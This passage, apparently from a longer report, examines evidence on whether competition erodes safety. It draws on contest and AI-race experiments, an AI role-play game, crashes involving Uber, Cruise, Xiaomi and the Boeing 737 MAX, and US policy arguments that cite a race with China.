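Game theorists calculate what rational competitors would do, but real people may behave differently. Researchers have studied this by paying volunteers to compete for small prizes and by running role-playing games about the future of AI.

### Contests in which risk did not pay

The closest evidence available in 2018 came from economists' experiments on contests. In *No guts, no glory* (2015), Eriksen and Kvaløy had 192 students in Norway play 15 rounds of a lottery. In each round, students received 100 new tokens and could bet as many as they liked. A bet had a one in five chance of returning four times the stake; otherwise, the student lost the stake. The student in each group who ended the round with the most tokens won a cash prize.

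The best bet was always zero. In a group of four, a student who bet less than the others would win whenever all three of them lost in the lottery, which had a 51% chance of happening. Most students didn't see this at first, and they bet more when the contest was more competitive:

| Contest | Average bet over 15 rounds | Students who bet something in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 17.8 | 65% |
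| Four players | 36.7 | 80% |
| Four players, who learned the winner's total each round | 50.5 | 93% |

Eriksen and Kvaløy varied the competition while keeping the best strategy the same, so their experiment is fairly good evidence that competition itself can make people take more risks. They could not establish why, but suspected that people follow a rule of thumb that winners take chances.

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared two-player and eight-player contests, and also varied how strongly performance decided the winner. Players were especially prone to take risks when both the number of players and the importance of performance were greater. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

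### An experiment modelled on an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built an online game based on the kind of many-round model that Han had helped to develop. Each player represented a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, under these rules:

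- Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Two Safe players earned 1 unit each that round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe therefore always paid 1.4 units more.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it had a 20% chance of ending, which made the expected length nine rounds.
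- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied shared the prize.
- A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

From the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han give, players who made the same choice in every round could expect to earn the following:

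| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players did much better if both stayed Safe. But a single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, one Unsafe move carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 units to 99. Some Unsafe play was therefore sensible even when the maximum risk was high.

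#### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk to help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers recruited 471 people and kept 338 in the main analysis, which covered 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time with a 60% maximum and 56.4% of the time with a 90% maximum. The study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how people played the race.

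After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is just statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which account for players' backgrounds and for their playing in pairs. The three groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% group but only 23% in the 60% group, so risk was not the only difference between them.

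#### The patterns found afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The regression coefficient was 0.607, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high as after the rival chose Safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time. This estimate is for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were roughly level with their rival.

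They also concluded that being ahead made players more careful, but this depended on what had happened in the previous round. Their coefficients imply the following:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

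Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so the increases applied more often than the reductions. When the regression combined these cases, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim in the study's title that falling behind drives unsafe development.

The rules also gave players who were behind a financial reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 units per round at no risk. In a real AI race, the loser's systems could also cause harm.

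Exploratory findings like these are weaker evidence than successful predictions, because someone who searches finished data for many patterns will probably find a few that arose by chance. The reduction in Unsafe play after both players had chosen Safe had a p-value of 0.048. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least that strong in about one test in 20. When the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the regression, the p-value rose to 0.113.

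The evidence that players copied each other is better, with a p-value of 0.002. But the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe play than others, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 and a p-value of 0.057. That lower estimate may be too cautious, because the software paired players at random, and some pairs could have chosen Unsafe more often throughout partly because the players copied each other early on.

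Fernández Domingos and Han recommended policies to reduce competitive pressure, but they never varied the competition. Every player had one rival and could win the same prize. Testing whether rivalry caused the Unsafe choices would have required a group who played alone or for a smaller prize. Unsafe paid more in every round, so people might often have chosen it without a rival. The Norwegian contests are better evidence about the effect of rivalry, although they did not involve developing technology.

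The researchers also simulated a population of players who tend to adopt whichever strategies earn the most. When the simulated players responded strongly to earnings, Unsafe play fell to about zero at a maximum risk of 90%, whereas real people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The simulation matched people's behaviour better only when the researchers assumed that players chose much more randomly, so it gives little extra support to their explanation.

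### Copying rivals and falling behind

The Norwegian students also tended to bet more when the previous round's winner, another student in their group, had finished with a high total. But if they saw that the winner had finished with exactly 100 tokens, and so had probably bet nothing, they were more likely to bet nothing themselves. People may therefore copy a rival's caution as well as risk-taking, provided they can see the cautious rival succeed.

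Other experiments give less support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of players pay for research until one knew enough to win a patent. Players put in the most effort when they were level and the least when they were behind. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Aghion and colleagues (2018), in which stronger competition increased research spending among firms that were level but reduced it among those that lagged. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind.

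The cost of catching up probably explains much of the difference. Research cost money in the patent races, so a losing player could save money by giving up. In the 2026 experiment, choosing Unsafe was faster and earned players more. Whether a laggard cuts corners may depend on whether doing so is cheap. The evidence is stronger that competitors push hardest when they are level, which is roughly what the 2013 model implies about small leads.

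### Role-playing the race

Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI, as an unstructured role-playing exercise. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

The game usually has four teams, two representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two representing technology companies. Each team has a budget and soft, hard and cyber power. In each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its AI research among the branches of a fixed "technology tree". A facilitator then decides what happens.

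In the games, companies generally raced each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop whoever was ahead from deploying a transformative system. Teams also made international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to who held power in the United States.

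These observations are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They come from a structured interview with three senior facilitators who had helped to design the game, run it and judge the results of players' actions. The game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which could have influenced what players did and what facilitators remembered.

The designers also built the game around a race to advanced AI, so the frequency of races is better evidence of their expectations than of how companies would behave. Nobody ran the same game without the rivalry, so the results don't show how many teams would have neglected safety anyway.

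The games are better suited to finding possibilities that a simple experiment leaves out. A player who can choose only Safe or Unsafe cannot bomb a rival's data centre, steal its software or propose a treaty. When players try such things in a game, policymakers have a reason to prepare for them, but they still don't know how likely they are.

### From volunteers to companies and governments

Players in the 2026 experiment received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, so a setback could cost them only a few pounds. Larger stakes might have made them more careful, but a larger prize would also have been more tempting.

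Companies and governments have lawyers, engineers and analysts who can find mistakes that one person misses. The students also learned with practice when the contest was simple. In the two-player version, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last, but in the four-player version without information about the winner, it rose only from 20% to 28%. An organisation might learn faster than the students, but it wouldn't get 15 rounds to practise a race to advanced AI.

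A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the results are more relevant to accident risk than to loss of control, as are those of the many-round model. Players might take fewer risks if their choices could hurt someone else, or more if someone else bore part of the harm.

Players also saw their rival's choice and accumulated risk after every round, whereas companies and governments rarely know this much about a competitor's safety work. Players still chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so watching a rival was not enough to produce restraint. They could not talk to each other or make a binding agreement, and Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing commitments and co-ordinated slowdowns next. To provide evidence about two governments, such a test would also need a group without rivals and a setback that harms both players.

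## Accident records: self-driving cars and aviation under competition

Companies have tested unfinished automated systems where mistakes can kill people, whereas volunteers in an experiment stand to lose only a few pounds. Official investigators have reconstructed some of the deaths in detail. Their findings are good evidence of how safety margins disappear, but weaker evidence of whether competition was the reason.

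### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies or assign blame.

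The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own sensors, computers and software. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but it never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
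| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
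| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along a lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people who did.

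The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but the car did not brake hard. Uber had built in a one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the operator to deal with a real emergency during that second, yet no alarm sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

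If the car had braked as hard as Uber allowed as soon as the delay began, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more. To save her, the car or the operator would have needed to react earlier.

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, got similar results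 with a crash dummy on a closed course. By December 2018 Uber had both systems working together, so the technical problem took at most nine months to solve.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

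Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a simpler tablet. A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department, so its head of operations also acted as safety manager.

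People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that usually works, so better software can make a human supervisor less reliable. This operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

### What the press reported about deadlines

The NTSB did not name a deadline or a rival as a cause. The closest its report comes is Uber's explanation that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road. That might be a sign of hurry, but a company with no competitors would also want to collect more data with the same staff.

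The evidence that Uber was hurrying came from journalists. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, summarised a New York Times report that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, and that some employees had objected to the change to one operator. ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported a more modest goal of winning regulatory approval by the end of the year to start testing such a service. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, described staff anxious to give their new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a smooth test ride in April.

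Uber also seems to have been far behind. According to Autofile (2018), its cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 20 kilometres between human interventions, while Waymo had reported nearly 9,000 in California. The companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but Uber was missing its own target.

These reports make it likely that Uber's managers felt pressed for time. The reports do not connect that pressure to most of the decisions that reduced the safety margin, such as switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber said publicly that it would remove human drivers on the same timetable as its competitors only if the cars proved safe, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car*.

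Uber may also have had reasons to hurry besides competition with Waymo. It lost money every quarter, paid human drivers a large part of each fare, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A single case cannot show how much the rivalry mattered, because that would require a comparison with a similar company that had no rivals.

Case histories also usually start from a crash and leave out companies that hurried just as much but were lucky, so they can't show how often competition leads to accidents. They are much better at showing how several small reductions in safety combine. In Tempe, each precaution that Uber removed or weakened would have mattered less if the others had still been in place.

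### Arizona against California

The competition around Uber was mainly American. Its leading rivals, Waymo and Cruise, were American, and US states were competing to attract test programmes.

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the required state permit, and California revoked the registrations of the company's 16 cars. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, publicly invited Uber to move, and it sent the cars there. The same month, the Arizona Department of Transportation advertised on its *Self-Driving Vehicles* page that the state was an ideal place for such tests partly because companies needed no special permit.

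Eight days after the crash, Ducey had Arizona suspend Uber's permission to test. But when the NTSB reported 20 months later, other companies could still test there exactly as Uber had. Pennsylvania learned more from the accident, and in July 2018 it published guidance asking companies to put a second operator in any car tested above 25 mph or give a single operator extra training. The state's testing permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one and used two operators.

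The federal government could have set a national minimum standard to stop the states from competing. Instead, the road-safety regulator asked developers for voluntary safety reports, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had received permits in California.

### Did the careful developers lose?

In racing models, careful developers can lose to careless ones. Uber cut precautions, as the 2013 model predicts a laggard will, but this did not win it the race. It stopped all road tests the day after the crash. In May 2018 it closed its Arizona testing centre and laid off 300 people. When it resumed testing in December, it used two operators and drove no faster than 25 mph around a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

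The crash alone did not end Uber's programme. A month later, Khosrowshahi said the company remained "absolutely committed" to autonomous cars, according to Automotive World. Uber handed off their development only later, as it tried to become profitable.

Legal liability seems to have mattered less than the interruption to testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family, so outsiders can't tell whether the payment was large enough to deter a company of Uber's size.

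Cruise lost its position more suddenly. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

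General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business that December. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was again only part of the reason. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 without such a crash.

Waymo kept its permits and became the largest American operator. Its success is evidence against the simple prediction that careful developers lose, but three companies are too few to show that caution wins. Waymo also started earlier than the others and had Alphabet's money. A poorer company that took the same precautions might have run out of funds before it carried any passengers.

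The penalties on Uber and Cruise came after crashes that regulators could trace to one company, but losing control of an AI system might leave no chance to correct the mistake afterward.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, according to Waymo. The company compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets. EVwire reports the differences, from which the approximate totals follow:

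| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| An airbag deployment | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The reductions were almost the same in Waymo's previous update, which covered about 170 million miles. The reductions are based on every crash involving a Waymo car, including those another driver caused.

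The most serious category contains only three crashes, which is compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The record is also too short to conclude much about deaths. American drivers have a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they might have had only two or three over this distance.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The IIHS noted that companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not how far their cars drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for its American rivals.

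The estimate also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with, and these include drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo would have a smaller advantage over a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking, which is the fairer comparison for somebody deciding whether to buy such a car.

Crash counts also leave out some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to a Verge article on the company's safety record. Such events rarely appear in the federal data because no collision occurs. A fleet that shares the same software could repeat this new kind of failure in many places.

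### The Xiaomi crash and China's response

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a Chinese highway and killed three people. Zhang Xinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that the driver-assistance system had been steering and that the driver took over seconds before the car hit a cement pole at 97 km/h. Officials had not blamed Xiaomi at that point. The case differs from a robotaxi crash because the SU7 was privately owned and its driver was supposed to watch the road at all times. It is more like the Tempe crash, where the human was also the last safeguard and had very little time to act.

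The industry ministry called carmakers to a meeting within three weeks. It told them to stop describing driver-assistance systems as "autonomous driving", to test software updates rigorously, and to get approval before sending certain updates to customers' cars, according to Caixin Global (2025). ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) explains that carmakers could no longer test unfinished features on customers. By July, regulators were finalising stricter safety standards, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

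This process began before the crash. Chinese regulators had issued a notice on software updates and recalls a month earlier, on 25 February, as CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes. The deaths probably led to stricter rules sooner and gave officials a reason to enforce them.

Orders for the SU7 fell by 55% from March to April, to about 36,000, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025). The crash may not account for the whole decline, because buyers were also complaining about how Xiaomi had marketed one version of the car.

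None of this shows that competition caused the crash. But the ban on exaggerated names suggests officials thought carmakers were competing to sound advanced, which could lead drivers to trust a system too much.

Arizona stopped one company without changing its rules, while China changed the rules for a whole industry. China did something similar in 2026, when it suspended new robotaxi permits for all operators after Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. These responses, like China's 2018 rules for road tests, count against the idea that China simply accepts more risk. But collective penalties reduce the benefit of caution, since a careful operator can lose months because of a rival's failure.

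### Boeing and Airbus

The Boeing 737 MAX is a stronger case of a rival affecting safety, because investigators named the rival. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. MCAS did not use machine learning.

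A US House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its report listed production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Plane and Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* quotes the committee as saying that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the new Airbus A320neo. Managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms to remind staff of the schedule, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

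The committee's report is better evidence of competitive pressure than the anonymous accounts from Uber. However, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (House Transportation Committee, 2020) attributes the report to the majority party's staff, and politicians have reasons to prefer a clear culprit. The committee also gave several causes without measuring how much each contributed, and engineers can make false assumptions about a sensor even when no rival is hurrying them.

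Boeing had customers who cared about safety, faced enormous liability and needed a regulator's approval. Those incentives normally keep airliners very safe, but they failed here, partly because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do some of its certification work and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own inspectors in Boeing's favour. A government that wants its national champion to beat a foreign one may be tempted to supervise it leniently, which is a reason to worry about AI companies that officials regard as national assets.

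Foreign regulators were a partial safeguard. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. A country that buys a rival's products can refuse unsafe ones, but it can do much less about a dangerous system the rival uses only at home.

### Why aviation has been slow to adopt AI

*Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes a study by Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, of whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI recklessly. Drawing on interviews with people in the industry, Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety. Companies were using AI to plan routes, predict when parts would need maintenance and advise human staff, but not to control planes. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation, the opposite of what one would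 expect in a simple arms race.

Hunt's preliminary view was that aviation showed a gentle race to the top on safety. Airlines share information about their mistakes because a crash by one reduces confidence in all of them. They also discourage competition over safety claims. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

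The study distinguishes two ways rules can change under competition. In the "Delaware effect", companies move to wherever the rules suit them, as Uber did when it left California for Arizona. In the "California effect", companies encourage governments to adopt stricter rules. Airlines fly between countries and need foreign regulators to accept their planes, so they have more to gain from common standards than a company testing cars in one city.

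Aviation's caution slows its adoption of AI. Certification normally requires engineers to analyse every possible input and output, as Hunt explained in Fortune (2020), which is impractical for many AI models because a tiny change in the input can produce a different result. Andy Taylor, who was trying to introduce AI at Heathrow's control tower, told Hunt that the main obstacle was the lack of safety rules for it. Companies were reluctant to invest in systems that future regulations might forbid, and Hunt expected the necessary standards to take years or even decades.

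These findings are encouraging but limited. In 2020 companies had barely begun to use AI in the functions that keep a plane in the air, so Hunt could not observe how they would behave if a rival gained a large advantage from it. The 737 MAX was also still grounded, so the industry was already alert to the dangers of rushing.

Neither aviation nor self-driving cars had detailed safety rules for AI, but the effects were almost opposite. A new aircraft system needs approval before it carries passengers, so the lack of rules kept AI out of the cockpit. In Arizona, a company could test self-driving cars on public roads unless something prohibited it, so Uber could decide for itself how safe its cars needed to be.

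## Speeches and policy documents: the race as an argument

When American politicians began to consider rules for AI in general, companies often replied that regulation would help China. Regulation could have that effect even if China was not racing, but companies could gain from making the argument whether or not it was true.

### What analysts argued in 2018 and 2019

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered both the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that states would become more likely to fight. They thought the race was partly real, since research groups were competing for a limited number of talented people and China had announced its ambitions. But they wanted researchers to look for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration.

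Their warning about rhetoric holds only if words change what governments and developers do. This is hard to test because the talk and the competition grew together. Military spending is one possible case. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The CSET estimate for 2018 had put the two governments' research spending at a similar level, though Wang may have meant a later year or a different kind of spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Warnings about China may have helped raise the budget, but AI also improved enormously in those years, which could explain the increase by itself.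 Even if the warnings did contribute, a larger military budget does not necessarily make AI less safe.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, expected many AI arms races rather than one between two countries. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), he reasoned that AI, unlike battleships or nuclear weapons, was software with many civilian uses, and that private companies were developing most of it. Companies in North America had invested $15–23 billion in AI in 2016, over ten times what the US government spent on its unclassified AI programmes. He therefore expected the technology to spread, and many countries and some armed groups to adapt it for their own purposes.

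Horowitz was right about how widely AI would spread, since anyone can now download an open-weight model. He underestimated the importance of hardware. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and the companies competing to build those models are mainly American and Chinese. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier developers, but it would not control what everyone else does with the models those developers release.

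Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, argued in *Killer Apps* (2019) that the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind, because it would make every country rush to deploy unsafe systems and so endanger itself as much as its opponents. He was worried about accidents rather than a robot uprising.

Scharre's conclusion depends on two premises. Governments that fear losing must be willing to deploy systems they have not tested properly, and the resulting failures must harm them more than being behind would. The evidence for the first is mixed. Uber reduced its precautions when it was behind, but Will Hunt found that military aviation was even slower than commercial aviation to adopt AI. Scharre's point about self-harm also partly weakens his argument, because generals whose weapons might kill their own troops have a good reason to test them. His worry is most convincing for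 failures that peacetime testing would not reveal. The second premise compares two harms that nobody has measured.

Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding criticised the arms-race comparison in 2018. They warned against zero-sum thinking, the assumption that whatever one country gains the other must lose. The record of AI research and business mostly supports them. American investors helped to fund Chinese AI companies, and many researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China. The zero-sum view is more accurate in military matters, because a country's security depends on its strength relative to its rivals.

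### How Americans used the rivalry against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made an early version of the argument to the US Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as face recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones. Chinese companies were indeed at or near the top of NIST's face-recognition tests that year. But the United States had no federal law on face recognition, so his warning could at most have discouraged Congress from passing one.

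A Transformer article traces this argument from 2018 to 2026. It draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it presents the case of people who think the race is overstated. It is a useful record of what companies said, but less reliable on whether their arguments worked.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection was that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and he did not give China as a reason. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report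 serious incidents.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 is very unlikely to have been the cause, since the 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

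The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the plan calls for the government to remove regulatory barriers and discourage state AI laws. In its suggestions for the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

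In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose the race to China. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the ban never became law.

Of these cases, only the revocation of Biden's order removed an existing safety rule, and its defenders cited R1 after the decision. The argument about China may still have had an effect, since legislators may have dropped ideas before writing a bill, and such decisions leave little trace.

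Americans also used the rivalry to argue for restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the danger from China when he called for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia argued that the United States would win by selling its technology to the world. Because fear of China can be used to argue for either policy, people who believe equally strongly in the threat still have to work out which policy would reduce it.

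The people making these arguments may be sincere, but they often have a financial interest. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

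### What it would take for a safety rule to hand China the lead

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulating to beat China makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and the lead improves national security by more than the missing safeguards reduce it.

Abiri rejects the first premise because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such percentages are weak evidence, but estimates of the gap in months also support Abiri, because a lead of three to seven months is not permanent. Still, the United States has kept a lead of roughly that size since 2023.

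The claim that regulation will hand China the lead could be true of some laws and false of others, depending on how each law affects development. Suppose an American company is three months ahead, and a law makes it test each model for two months before release while Chinese developers face no delay. If the company can train its next model during the tests, every release comes two months late, but the delays do not accumulate, and the company stays a month ahead. If it has to finish testing before it starts training the next model, it loses two months per model and falls behind after the second one.

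Abiri makes the stronger claim that good regulation can speed up innovation, for instance by giving companies clear rules. But much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation, and it is doubtful that those findings apply to companies training AI models.

The third premise is the most important and the hardest to test. Abiri thinks deregulation would help attackers spread false information, give more people access to biological weapons and eventually produce systems nobody can control. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be almost as bad might still prefer to take these risks. The enmity term in the 2013 model represents the same trade-off.

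### Whether China is racing towards AGI

The case for an American sprint is stronger if China is sprinting too, whether towards AGI or towards superintelligence, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI far more capable than AGI. Chinese government documents give these goals little attention:

- The 2017 plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, but its numerical targets were for the output of AI industries.
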